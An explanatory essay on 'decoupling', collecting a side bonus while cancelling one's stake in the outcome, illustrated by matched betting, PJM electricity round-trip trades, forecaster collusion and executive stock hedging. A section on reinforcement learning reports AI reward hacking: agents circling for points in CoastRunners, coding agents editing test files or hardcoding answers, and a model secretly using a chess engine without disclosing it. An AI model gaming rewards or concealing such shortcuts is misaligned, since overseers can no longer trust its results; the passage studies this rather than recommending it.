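# How agents cancel their stake in an outcome and keep the bonus

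## What it means to cancel the stake and keep the bonus

Many reward schemes include both outcome pay, which rises and falls with the result the payer cares about, and a bonus for something that usually accompanies that result, such as trading volume or progress towards a goal. An agent (any person, firm or computer program that acts for the reward) can sometimes cancel its stake in the outcome and still collect the bonus. This happens in financial markets, executive pay, tax law, subsidy programmes and the training of artificial intelligence. Bookmakers' free bets are the simplest example, because the customer can calculate every amount beforehand.

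### A free bet

A bookmaker gives a new customer a £10 free bet at decimal odds of 5.0. Decimal odds are the total a winning bettor gets back for each pound staked, so an ordinary £10 bet at 5.0 returns £50. The bookmaker does not return the stake on this free bet, so the customer gets £40 if the result happens and nothing if it does not. The customer then bets against the same result on a betting exchange, where bettors take bets from one another, at odds of 5.2 with a stake of £7.77. The exchange charges 5% commission on winnings.

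If the result happens, the free bet pays £40, the exchange bet costs 4.2 × £7.77 = £32.63, and the customer keeps £7.37. If it does not happen, the free bet pays nothing, and the customer wins £7.77 on the exchange and keeps £7.38 after 39p commission. The two amounts are equal, apart from a penny of rounding, because the exchange stake was set at £40 divided by (5.2 − 0.05).

Bettors call this matched betting. Sporting Life, a betting and racing site, says they usually keep 75% of a free bet's value when the stake isn't returned, which is about what the example gives. In *The Economics of Free Bets*, Whelan (2026) studied a version with a second bookmaker instead of the exchange, using two American sportsbooks' odds on 6,259 professional tennis matches. The best guaranteed return was about 61 cents per dollar of free bet. Roughly a fifth of the 25,036 quotes gave more than 58 cents, so the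 opportunity is common, at least in tennis.

Sportsbooks hand out free bets to attract and keep customers, hoping to profit later when those customers bet their own money. On average this seems to work. In an Irish experiment, *Effects of inducements on sports gambling and decision-errors*, people who saw offers spent over 10% more than people who did not, and were three times as likely to pick a bad bet. The University of Bristol's *Study shows bombarding gamblers with offers greatly increases betting and gambling harm* describes a trial in which gamblers who opted out of direct marketing placed 23% fewer bets and spent 39% less than those who kept receiving it. The marketing included free bets among other things, so the trial cannot isolate their effect. A systematic review, *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?*, found that such inducements raised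 betting among people who bet on races, with less clear results for people who bet on sports.

The matched bettor placed a bet with the bookmaker without gambling on the result. The exchange's odds imply a 1 in 5.2 chance of that result, so the free bet cost the bookmaker £40 ÷ 5.2, or £7.69, on average. The customer took £7.38 of that and the exchange took the rest. Sportsbooks regard matched betting as abuse of their promotions, and Whelan notes that a customer who places both bets with the same firm is likely to lose the account.

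### The general form

An agent's total gain under a scheme of this kind is

G = b·x + s·a − c

The outcome, x, is measured relative to what the market expects, so a fairly priced bet on x is worth nothing on average. The coefficient b is the agent's exposure, which is how much its total gain changes for each unit change in x, counting everything it holds or does. The agent does a units of the rewarded activity and receives s for each. A hedge is a position or action whose gains and losses offset those of another, and c is the cost of hedging.

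In the free bet example, b is £40, because before hedging the customer is £40 better off if the result happens than if it does not. The side payment s·a is the free bet's average worth, £7.69. The exchange bet has an exposure of −£40, which brings b to within a penny of zero, and the commission makes c about 31p. The customer keeps £7.38. The phrase "counting everything" matters in the definition of exposure because the bookmaker sees only its own half of the position, and its records still show the customer with an exposure of £40.

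Decoupling means bringing exposure near zero while still collecting the side payment. It is worthwhile when s·a exceeds c plus whatever the agent gives up by not doing the task, including any bonus the agent would have earned honestly, net of the effort. A matched bettor gives up very little, but an employee who could have earned a large performance payment may sensibly choose not to decouple for a small bonus.

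The cost c alone can determine whether hedging is worthwhile. On Whelan's figures, with a bookmaker's margin of 4.5%, the free bet with the best guaranteed return is worth about 75 cents on the dollar unhedged and 61 cents hedged, so the hedge costs around 14 cents. Longer odds raise the free bet's average value, but they also require a larger hedging stake, on which the bookmaker takes its margin. Once the chance of winning falls below the margin, the guaranteed return turns negative, so the customer has no reason to cancel the exposure, though they still can.

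Bookmakers can deliberately raise c. A wagering requirement makes the customer bet the bonus several times over before withdrawing it, and the bookmaker takes a margin on each bet. In *Proposal 1*, the Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, accepted that operators sometimes need low requirements to stop people from simply withdrawing "free" money. It also noted that some operators required bets of 60 times the bonus, and it capped the requirement at 10 times from 19 January 2026. At the cap, a £10 bonus requires £100 of bets, which cost the customer £4.50 on average at a 4.5% margin, and most honest customers pay this too.

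Agents can get b close to zero in several ways. The matched bettor holds opposite positions. A trader with two accounts can do the same by buying in one what she sells in the other, and collect a reward for volume. An executive paid in company shares can pay a bank to bear any fall in the price. An investor can shed the risk of a holding but keep a right that came with it, such as a vote or a tax credit. A program that earns points for each step towards a goal can take the step, undo it and take it again. An agent with a bonus for accurate forecasts can predict its own failure with complete confidence and then fail on purpose. This last agent may leave b unchanged, but it removes the risk from its stake by fixing x.

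A risk-free bonus is a net gain the agent can secure whatever the outcome, without doing the task. Some reward schemes allow one and others do not. *Evaluating betting odds and free coupons using desirability* (2019) looks for combinations of bets that turn a bookmaker's coupon into a sure gain. The same search can be used to test any reward scheme for a risk-free bonus.

### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

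Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by giving it numerical rewards for what it does. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their makers, gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot receives positive rewards for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative ones for breaking it. It tries different actions, and training makes the ones that scored well more likely. RL researchers call the resulting rule for how to act a policy.

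The reward for bringing the mug closer is a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate steps. In the terms used above, it is a side payment. Designers add shaping rewards because an agent may learn nothing from the outcome alone. NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is so hard that an untrained agent would practically never win and receive a reward for winning. Researchers commonly train agents on the game's score instead, which counts monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. Dharna and colleagues recount that in a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the first few levels and killed monsters over and over.

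The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players also earn points for hitting targets along the course. An RL agent trained on the score steered into a lagoon and turned in circles, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players. An RL agent usually has no exchange on which to bet against itself, but this one didn't need an exchange because its own driving determined the outcome. Here c was close to zero, and s·a was more than a completed race would have earned.

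Decoupling requires only that the scheme rewards it and that the agent tries enough things. The agent does not have to plan it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, observes that simple algorithms found such behaviour more or less by accident, and that training then reinforced it because it scored well. Some recent language models, by contrast, write out their intention to fool the grader before they do so.

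Researchers call the wider phenomenon reward hacking: scoring well on the reward as written while doing badly at what it was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They take two reward functions, a true one that captures what the designer wants and a proxy that the agent actually receives, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

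J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of rewards is hackable if the two rank some policies in opposite orders. The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each of which the owner values at 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the latter. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen, no such reversal is possible, so the pair is unhackable.

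That second result is fragile. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent may choose among all policies, including ones that act partly at random, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. Adding a bonus to an outcome-based reward therefore almost always makes it hackable. The theorem is strong but slightly awkward in practice, because it puts harmless bonuses in the same class as ruinous ones. The paper calls its definitions conservative because they count a proxy as hackable if optimising it could ever make things worse, however unlikely that is.

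The definition is still in use, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates it almost unchanged. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a version closer to what a payer would complain about, in which reward hacking must actually occur, not just be possible. It counts only training that shifts a model towards outputs that raise the proxy and degrade the true objective.

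Decoupling and tampering with the score are different kinds of reward hacking. A customer who broke into the bookmaker's computer and changed a losing bet to a winning one would be tampering, whereas the matched bettor leaves every record accurate. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built an environment in which a coding agent could cheat by editing the files that test its work, or by writing a program that merely contains the expected answers. Editing the files is tampering. Writing in the answers leaves the scorer intact, but it is not decoupling either, because the agent's reward depends entirely on the tests and it would have no separate bonus to keep after cancelling its stake in them.

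The line around tampering is somewhat blurred. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering, if the effects of tampering are visible in the world state that the function takes as input. Still, the two faults need different repairs. The designer has to protect the scorer against tampering, but protecting it better doesn't fix decoupling, because there the score was already correct and the designer was rewarding the wrong thing.

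Published rates of reward hacking mostly pool these cases, so the two below can't be used as rates of decoupling. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on tasks that allowed several shortcuts, including score tampering, and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which averages over 25 scenarios, recorded cheating in 8.0% of runs by Gemini 4 Neon, a model Google DeepMind released in November 2026.

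### When a hedge is harmless

Many people and firms hedge their risks, and nobody objects. A homeowner who buys fire insurance nearly eliminates her financial exposure to fire. Her insurer spreads its risk over thousands of houses and passes some of it to other insurers. She pays for a promise of money after a fire, and the insurer's hedging makes that promise worth more.

Bookmakers do the same. *Optimal Bookmaking* (2019) says that a bookmaker ideally sets its prices so that the bets it has taken cover all the payouts and leave a profit, whoever wins. If too much money arrives on one side, the bookmaker raises the price of that side and lowers the price of the other. Firms that make markets in shares work similarly, quoting prices to both buyers and sellers and trying to keep their own holdings small. The bookmaker and the matched bettor therefore both make a gain that does not depend on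 the result, but they differ in whether the other party gets what it was paying for. Ordinary bettors want someone to accept the bet and pay the winners, which a hedged bookmaker still does, whereas the bookmaker wanted a customer who would gamble, which a hedged customer does not do.

Some schemes are designed to provide the hedge. In *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020), a forecaster insures the people who rely on its forecasts. Each person picks a stake b, up to a limit, and receives b(Y − μ) − |b|c, where Y is what happens, μ is the forecast and c is a charge per unit of stake. This is the formula for total gain, with Y − μ as the outcome and no bonus. Someone who would suffer if the forecast proved wrong picks b to cancel that loss. The forecaster can keep its long-run loss vanishingly small, even against users who try to exploit it, and users can act on the forecast without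 fearing its errors.

The test is whether the payer still gets what it pays for. A company pays its managers in shares so that they lose money when the company does badly, and a manager who hedges keeps the pay without bearing that risk. By contrast, a trading venue that rewards firms for posting prices still gets those prices if the firms hedge afterwards, so the hedging is mostly the firms' own business.

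Applying the test requires knowing what the payer wanted, which payers do not always say. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays chess after being told that the game measures "your ability". In all 20 attempts, the model used a chess engine, a program far stronger than any human player, and never disclosed it. Hoang then defined ability as what the model could work out by its own thinking, and it used the engine in none of five attempts. The second sample is small, but the result suggests that some apparent hacking is a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. A bookmaker has less excuse for being vague, since it can write its terms as narrowly as it likes, and the matched bettor usually knows what the free bet was for.

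## Holding opposite positions that cancel out

The matched bettor holds opposite bets with two firms, and neither firm sees the whole position. In the summer of 2010, several American electricity traders held opposite positions in a single market, for the same hours and in the same amounts. They collected millions of dollars from a fund that the market's operator, PJM Interconnection, was distributing by volume. PJM runs the wholesale electricity market in a region of 13 states from Illinois to North Carolina. Most of the public record comes from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates such markets and obtained the traders' emails and instant messages.

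### Betting on a price difference

Electricity has a different price at each point on PJM's grid, because lines get congested and lose some power as heat. PJM sets a day-ahead price the day before delivery and a real-time price on the day itself. An up-to-congestion trade is a bet that the price difference between two points will be larger in real time than it was day-ahead. The trader picks the two points and states the most she will pay for the difference. If the day-ahead difference is no higher than her bid, the trade goes through, or "clears". She then pays the day-ahead difference and receives the real-time one. In an example from FERC's *Order to Show Cause and Notice of Proposed Penalty* (2014), a trader bids up to $15 and the day-ahead difference is $10. If the real-time difference is $20, she gains $10, and if it is $5, she loses $5, before fees.

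These trades began as a way for firms moving real power to limit what they paid for congestion. FERC also let speculators make them, because their bets tend to pull day-ahead prices towards real-time prices. Speculators have no electricity to send, but until September 2010 PJM's rules still made them reserve transmission space for every trade. FERC's *Order to Show Cause and Notice of Proposed Penalty* (2015) puts the list price of a reservation at 67 cents per megawatt-hour (MWh), plus about 20 cents of other charges. Some reservations were free, and discounts often reduced the price of the rest.

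The side payment came from the charges for power lost in transmission. Losses grow faster than the load on a line, so an extra MWh loses more than the average one. PJM charged everybody at the rate for the extra MWh, so it took in more than the losses cost and had to pay out the surplus. Under a method that FERC accepted in 2009, PJM divided each hour's surplus in proportion to the MWh that each participant delivered to customers, exported, or cleared in up-to-congestion trades with paid transmission.

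Some participants in the 2009 proceeding warned that traders would trade just to raise their volume and collect more of the surplus, while others assured FERC that they would not.

### The sum for one pair

Let D be the day-ahead price difference from A to B, R the real-time difference, m the surplus payment per MWh and f the fees per MWh. A trader who buys one MWh from A to B, and at the same time one MWh from B to A, gets

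A to B: R − D + m − f

B to A: −R + D + m − f

Both together: 2(m − f).

In the formula for total gain, the outcome x is R − D, and the trader's exposure b is +1 on the first trade and −1 on the second, so the prices cancel out. The side payment is 2m and the cost of getting it is 2f. If m is greater than f, the pair of trades makes money however prices move.

On 7 July 2010, City Power Marketing, a small Florida trading firm, held opposite positions of 450 megawatts each for 24 hours, or 21,600 MWh in all. FERC staff calculated that it received $42,462 ($1.97 per MWh) and spent $18,883 (87 cents per MWh). That left a profit of $23,579 for the day, or about $2.18 for each pair of opposite megawatt-hours.

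The bonus still carried some risk. PJM published the payment only afterwards, and in mild weather it could be less than the fees. The payment also shrank as more people traded for it, since the hour's surplus was fixed. Both halves of the pair also had to clear. PJM capped bids at $50, and on 6 July the price difference on one of City Power's routes went above that for three hours. One half of the pair failed to clear, so the firm was exposed again and lost about $41,000 in a day.

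### Chen, Powhatan and City Power

Houlian Chen, a power engineer, had traded on price differences since 2007 through his own company, HEEP Fund. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2015), he learned in October 2009 that his past trades qualified retroactively for surplus payments. A fund he traded for lost about $30,000 in November, but with the back payments it stood to gain more than $400,000. Its investors, led by the brothers Kevin and Richard Gates, set up a new company, Powhatan Energy Fund, to do more of this trading. Chen agreed to trade 20 megawatts for Powhatan for every megawatt he traded for HEEP.

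His first hedges were approximate. He bought from A to B and from B to C, where prices at A and C usually moved together. On 30 May 2010 those prices diverged, and he lost $176,000 in three hours. From 1 June he used exact round trips, from A to B and back. By 3 August he had made about 12,000 round trips, and neither half of any trip had failed. He had also reserved more than 16.6 million MWh of transmission, over 10% of all day-ahead reservations in PJM. He set up another company, CU Fund, to keep all the profit from some of the trades.

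FERC put the net profits at about $4.7 million, of which Powhatan made $3.47 million, CU Fund $1.08 million and HEEP $0.17 million. Other market participants lost over $10 million. Hundreds of firms lost money, and some utilities lost heavily. More than 20 participants lost over $100,000 each, and the largest loss was $1.45 million. The traders thus kept less than half of the money they diverted, and presumably spent the rest on fees.

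City Power's owner, Stephen Tsingas, found the method by watching a competitor. Everyone could see transmission reservations, and on 3 July he and his partner worked out why the competitor was making such large ones. They placed their first round trip the same day. The partner later wrote in a message, "it isn't trading – it's playing the rules". A month after the trades ended, City Power joined other firms in a filing that condemned trading of this kind.

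Besides round trips, City Power made $106,401 trading between two points whose prices were always the same, so that a single trade had no exposure. When the partner worried that this looked too obvious, Tsingas moved to the route with the next smallest price changes, which he had found with a tool built to rank routes by how little their prices changed. FERC staff attributed $455,730 of the firm's $1,278,358 profit to round trips. The other 64% came from one-way trades, which neither a ban on matched opposite trades nor paying on net positions would have caught.

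### The defence and the regulator's answer

The traders had a reasonable case. PJM's tariff, the rulebook FERC had approved, did not forbid round trips. They had paid the fees, made no false statements about the trades and placed every bid where PJM could see it. They pointed out that wind farms sell power at a loss to collect a tax credit, and nobody calls that fraud. Powhatan called exploiting loopholes a "time-honored tradition" that helps rule-makers find their mistakes, while Chen denied that there was a loophole.

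They also argued that the trades did carry risk. They said that if one half failed to clear, the other might make a large profit, and that Chen had hoped for such a "home run". FERC found no mention of this in messages from the time, and Chen had testified that he was trying to make both halves clear. His bids had been above the day-ahead difference in every hour of the preceding 12 months. City Power's $41,000 loss suggests that the risk was real, but it looks more like a risk a trader would pay to avoid than one he would hope for.

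FERC answered that a trader can commit fraud without breaking a tariff. Since 2003 it had treated wash trades as manipulative, defining them as trades that are arranged in advance to cancel out and that involve no economic risk. In its view, round trips met both conditions, because a risk too small to matter in practice counts as no risk. It also found round trips deceptive, because the traders submitted each half as a separate bid that looked like an ordinary bet on prices. The traders replied that PJM could see the data. PJM did have the data, but nobody had programmed its software to match one half with the other.

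FERC compared the scheme to "Death Star", an Enron strategy in which traders scheduled power in a circle and collected credits worth more than the scheduling cost. Powhatan objected that California's grid operator could see only part of Enron's circle, while PJM could see all of Chen's trades. The distinction is fair, but it bears more on concealment than on whether the trades did anything useful.

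PJM was returning an overcharge rather than buying a service, so it is harder to say what it was paying for. The refunds the traders received took money from the people who had been overcharged, and their reservations kept other firms from using the lines, although one could argue that the traders had paid for transmission and were as entitled to the refund as anyone. Speculators help the market by moving day-ahead prices closer to real-time ones, which a round trip does not do. FERC seems right about the trades, but it had approved the formula after hearing what might happen. Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi face the same problem if they reward volume.

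### How the cases ended

FERC proposed and then assessed penalties far above the profits, and the traders refused to pay. FERC sued them in federal court, but none of the cases reached trial.

| Defendants | Profit FERC sought | Penalties assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| City Power and Tsingas | $1.28 million | $15 million | Settled in 2017 for $11.72 million |
| Chen, HEEP and CU Fund | $1.25 million | $13 million | Settled in 2021 for $600,000 |
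| Powhatan | $3.47 million | $16.8 million | Default judgment in 2023 for the full amount |

FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2017) sets out City Power's settlement, which required a $9 million penalty from the firm, a $1.42 million penalty from Tsingas and the repayment of $1.3 million in profits. Tsingas also accepted a three-year trading ban. The defendants neither admitted nor denied the violations. The total was about nine times the profit, but it also settled a charge that the firm had misled investigators about the instant messages, so it doesn't show the penalty for the trades alone.

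Chen paid less than half of what his two funds had made. Mondaq's *Powhatan Update* puts the settlement at under 5% of the sum FERC had sought from him and the funds. He also accepted a two-year trading ban and agreed to testify against Powhatan.

Powhatan filed for bankruptcy in February 2022. PJM's *Powhatan Update* (2023) records the following year's judgment for $3,465,108 in profits and $16.8 million in penalties. The law firm Sidley Austin explains in *FERC v. Powhatan Energy Fund, LLC Saga Ends With Default Judgment* that FERC had agreed to collect only through its claim in the bankruptcy. Kevin Gates had considered something like this in March 2010, when he wrote that if PJM demanded its money back, "we'd bankrupt our company and not pay PJM". A company that can go bankrupt limits its owners' exposure to penalties as well as to prices.

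### Insuring a decision with a forecast

These traders were professionals with software and a lot of money at stake. Experimental economists want to know whether ordinary people hedge too, because they often pay participants both for a decision and for an accurate forecast of what others will do. A cautious participant could make a risky decision and then forecast that others will act in the way that makes it go badly, so that one payment insures the other. The researcher then wouldn't learn what the participant believes or what she would have done without the insurance.

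Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2008), in *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, tested this on 60 students in London, in groups of ten. The students played a game in which a first player either stops, giving both players 10 points, or trusts the second. If the second player cooperates, both get 14. If not, the first gets 7 and the second gets 17. Everyone chose what to do as second player, guessed how many of the other nine had chosen to cooperate, and then chose what to do as first player. A guess g earned

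15 × [1 − ((t − g)/9)²]

points, where t was the true number. A first player who trusts does badly when few others cooperate, so she can insure herself by guessing low.

Half the students received both payments, at 50p a point. The other half received only one, chosen at random at the end, at £1 a point. If people hedge, the first group should trust more often, or its trusting players should guess lower. But 16 of 30 trusted in the first group and 17 of 30 in the second, and their average guesses were nearly the same, at 6.13 and 6.18. With so few trusting players, the comparison could easily have missed a difference of half a person in the average guess.

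The researchers then made the opportunity easier to see. Another 38 students chose between a sure 10 points and a stock that paid 14 with a 51% chance and 7 otherwise. They also guessed how many of nine such stocks would do well. Five is the best guess, but an investor who wants insurance should guess four. Only 2 of the 25 investors guessed four, while 4 guessed six, which makes no sense as insurance. Of the 13 students who did not invest, and so had no investment to insure, 4 also guessed four, so the two investors had probably made a mistake.

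That null result is less surprising given how little the hedge did. Guessing four instead of five costs an investor only about 0.03 points on average, which is under 2p, but it lowers the standard deviation of their total pay only from about 3.6 points to 3.5. The reduction is small because the forecast payment varies much less than the payment it is supposed to offset.

The published version of the study, *Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2010), is more qualified. It reports that hedging is not a major problem unless the opportunity is very prominent. When the opportunity was easy to see and the incentive was strong, many participants found and used it. Some also expected others to hedge and changed their own choices, so hedging can also distort the choices of people who do not hedge. City Power's owner, by comparison, found his opportunity only after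 seeing a competitor use it.

Their remedy is the payment rule from the second group: pay for the decision or the forecast, chosen at random, and double the rate so that the average incentive stays the same. Write δ for the points from the decision, γ for those from the forecast, and u for how much a participant values money. When the experimenter pays both, she maximises the average value of u((δ + γ)/2), where a high γ can make up for a low δ. When the experimenter pays one, she maximises

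½ E[u(δ)] + ½ E[u(γ)],

where E is the average over what might happen. The forecast now affects only the second term, so it cannot protect her against a bad decision. This holds however cautious she is, provided she weighs the two possibilities by their probabilities.

The alternatives are weaker. Blanco and colleagues note that not paying for forecasts removes the hedge but makes the answers noisier, and that a small payment only makes hedging less attractive. Some experimenters pay for a forecast about a player other than the participant's own partner, which Blanco and colleagues say reduces the problem more.

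### Forecasters who collude

A forecaster with no other stake in the outcome has nothing to hedge on her own, but two forecasters who disagree can hedge with each other. Suppose a client pays each of them by a quadratic score, 1 − (y − p)², where p is the stated probability of an event and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. This rule is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster working alone does best on average by stating what she believes. Now suppose one forecaster believes 40% and the other 80%, and they agree to both say 60%.

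| | Honest 40% | Honest 80% | Honest total | Total if both say 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.60 | 1.68 |
| Event does not happen | 0.84 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 1.28 |

They gain 0.08 either way. For any two beliefs p and q, they gain (p − q)²/2 by both reporting the average, so the gain grows with their disagreement. The outcome y cancels out, as the prices did in the round trip.

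They still have to share the gain, because the agreement helps one and hurts the other, depending on whether the event happens. If it happens, the 40% forecaster pays the other 0.16. If it does not, the 80% forecaster pays 0.24. Either way, each ends up 0.04 better off than by reporting honestly. The side deal is a bet between them at the odds implied by 60%, and the client pays the extra 0.04 that each receives.

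Besides losing the 0.08, the client may be misled about how certain the forecast is. It sees two experts both report 60% and may take their agreement as a sign of confidence, although their beliefs differ widely. A client that only wanted the average still gets the right number but overpays for it.

Chun and Shachter (2011), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, showed that this is a general weakness of paying forecasters by strictly proper scores. The quadratic rule only makes the arithmetic easier. With a logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, the same two forecasters would both report about 62% and together gain 0.18 whatever happened. An intermediary could collect forecasts from many people, submit one combined figure, and keep the difference.

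Paying only one of the two forecasters, chosen by a coin toss, does not fix this. If they share the money, saying 60% still raises their average total by 0.04 whether or not the event happens. Random payment works in the laboratory because a person can't use a payment she doesn't receive to insure another payment, but here the gain is in the average of the two scores.

Paying each forecaster her score minus the average of the others' scores only partly prevents gains from collusion. With only two forecasters, the payments add up to zero, so they gain nothing by colluding. With a third who isn't colluding, the pair gains a guaranteed total of 0.04, all at the third forecaster's expense.

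Another approach is to take forecasts in sequence and pay each person for improving on the previous one, as the economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule does. If the colluders forecast consecutively, their total payment depends only on the second one's forecast, and no forecast pays more than an honest one in both outcomes. But if an outsider forecasts between them and doesn't react to the first colluder's forecast, the colluders can again both say 60% and gain the full 0.08.

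In *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) looked for payment rules that remove the sure gain. In *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) found strictly proper rules that do so for any group of colluders. Under these rules, a group's total pay depends only on the average of its members' reports, so replacing 40% and 80% with 60% and 60% leaves the total unchanged. Moving the average lowers the group's pay in at least one outcome. The drawback is that each person's payment depends on everyone's reports, which makes it harder to explain to forecasters why they should expect to earn the most by reporting honestly.

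## Executives who hedge their own stock pay

The electricity traders cancelled one trade with another in the same market, but an executive paid in shares can cancel her stake through a private contract with a bank. Pay in shares gives managers a stake in the company's results and helps to attract and keep good ones. Colonnello, Curatola and Xia (2022) point out in *Trading Away Incentives* that shares can attract a manager even if she doesn't bear their risk, but can motivate her only if she does.

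Executives often have good reason to want less of the risk that comes with stock pay, since their savings and their jobs both depend on one company. Companies usually forbid them to sell newly granted shares for some years. But Dye and Sridhar (2016) write in *Hedging Executive Compensation Risk through Investment Banks* that a company with such a rule may still let its chief executive hedge through an investment bank in the meantime.

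### Passing the risk to a bank

In 1994 Lorne Weil, chief executive of the betting-equipment company Autotote, signed a five-year contract with Bankers Trust. The bank agreed to bear any fall in the price of 500,000 of his shares, then worth $13.4 million, and to pay him a standard interest rate minus 2%. In return, Weil agreed to give the bank any rise in the price. The shares later fell by 20%, so the bank lost about $2.7 million that Weil would otherwise have lost. In *Insiders' Use of Hedging Instruments* (2009), Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy describe the deal and credit it with helping to start an industry.

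Weil's contract was an equity swap. It eliminated his exposure to those shares, as a sale would have, but he owed no capital gains tax yet because he had not sold them. Congress removed that advantage in 1997 by treating such swaps as sales. Most executives then turned to contracts that left them with some of the price risk, which still let them postpone the tax.

The simplest of these is the zero-cost collar. Suppose an executive owns 100,000 shares at $100 each. She buys the right to sell them to a bank at $90 in a year, and sells the bank the right to buy them at $112. She pays nothing at the start because the two rights have the same price. At the end of the year, her position per share is as follows.

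| Share price | Bank pays her | She pays the bank | Her total | What another $1 on the price adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $30 | 0 | $90 | 0 |
| $80 | $10 | 0 | $90 | 0 |
| $95 | 0 | 0 | $95 | $1 |
| $110 | 0 | 0 | $110 | $1 |
| $130 | 0 | $18 | $112 | 0 |
| $150 | 0 | $38 | $112 | 0 |

She is fully exposed to changes in the stock price between $90 and $112, and not at all outside that range. On a holding of $10 million, she can lose at most $1 million and gain at most $1.2 million. If she is considering a gamble that could send the price to either $60 or $150, the collar removes most of her reason to care which price results.

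She keeps her salary and title, and she still votes all 100,000 shares and collects the dividends. The company's proxy statement, which it sends to shareholders before their annual vote, still lists her as the owner of 100,000 shares.

The table applies only to the last day. While the collar has a year to run, her exposure is well below one full share even at $100, because the price could still end up beyond either limit. The Black–Scholes option formula, ignoring interest and dividends, gives an exposure of about 28 cents for each $1 change in the price of a share with a volatility of 30% a year. By the same formula, her right to sell is worth $7.01 a share and the bank's right to buy is worth $7.52. The "zero-cost" collar therefore costs her about 51 cents a share, or $51,000 in total, which is the bank's margin.

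Real collars tend to leave more room for gains than the one in the example. Among those that Bettis and colleagues examined, the median floor was also 10% below the share price, but the median ceiling was 41% above it. The median contract ran for almost three years.

A prepaid variable forward gives the executive cash up front as well as this protection. She promises to deliver shares to the bank later, usually in about three years, and the bank immediately pays her 80% to 90% of their present value. If the price ends up below the floor, she hands over all the shares and owes nothing more. If it has risen, she hands over only enough shares to cover the debt, and above the ceiling she also gives the bank part of the gain. The median floor was only 1% below the share price, so these contracts covered nearly all of any fall. The median cash payment was $3.4 million and the average was $13 million.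 Some contracts let the executive repay in cash at the end and keep the shares and their votes.

Exchange funds, which date from the 1960s, let executives from many different companies spread their risk by pooling their shares. Often 50 or more people contribute, and each owns a slice of the fund. If 50 executives contribute equal amounts, a $1 fall in one company's shares costs that company's executive about 2 cents. She still carries plenty of risk, but little of it depends on how well she runs her company. For members to avoid an immediate tax bill, the fund must hold at least a fifth of its assets in things that do not trade publicly, such as property. Members typically stay for seven years.

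### Who hedged, and what happened next

In *Managerial Ownership, Incentive Contracting, and the Use of Zero-Cost Collars* (2001), Bettis, Bizjak and Lemmon studied 89 collars and swaps that insiders arranged between 1996 and 1998. These deals generally involved high-ranking insiders and cut their effective ownership by about 25% on average, so the typical insider in the sample still kept most of their stake.

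The 2009 study was much larger, covering 2,010 hedges by 1,181 insiders at 911 companies between 1996 and 2006. The researchers used forms that insiders file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Insiders reported hedges in a less-read table on these forms, often only in a footnote. Before June 2003 they could also file on paper, so staff at a data company read those filings by hand. This turned up 444 prepaid forwards from 1996 to 2002, compared with 74 in an earlier keyword search of electronic filings. Bettis and colleagues still think they missed some, because insiders were long unsure whether they had to report hedges.

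Insiders here include outside investors who owned over 10% of a company, as well as executives. These investors accounted for 58% of the swaps. Chief executives and board chairs made up 41% of the insiders who used exchange funds, and executives below them tended to prefer collars and forwards.

The share returns below are relative to companies of similar size in the same industry, over the 250 trading days (about a year) before the hedge and the 250 after it.

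| Hedge | Average share of holding hedged | Return in the year before | Return in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-cost collar | 31% | +40% | −22% |
| Prepaid variable forward | 28% | +17% | −8% |
| Exchange fund | 9% | +37% | +11% |

People who simply want to spread their risk would be expected to hedge after the share price rises, because the rise leaves them with more money in one company. The fall afterwards is harder to explain that way. Bettis and colleagues think insiders used some collars and forwards to act on bad news before other investors heard it. Companies where insiders had used these contracts were also more likely to face shareholder lawsuits and to correct their published earnings later. No fall followed the use of exchange funds, which are a poor way to act on a secret because they can take months to assemble and need many members to agree on terms.

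This is suggestive, but an executive can notice that her company's shares look expensive without having inside information. Many of the hedges date from around 2000, when the technology boom ended, and comparing companies within an industry may not remove all of the boom's effects. The study's published version, from 2015, found that hedging was more common at companies whose shares were overvalued. The SEC's *Disclosure of Hedging by Employees, Officers and Directors* (2018) reports that this version found no significant link between hedging and changes in earnings management, investment or company risk. Insiders may well have timed their hedges profitably, but it is much less clear that they ran their companies differently afterwards.

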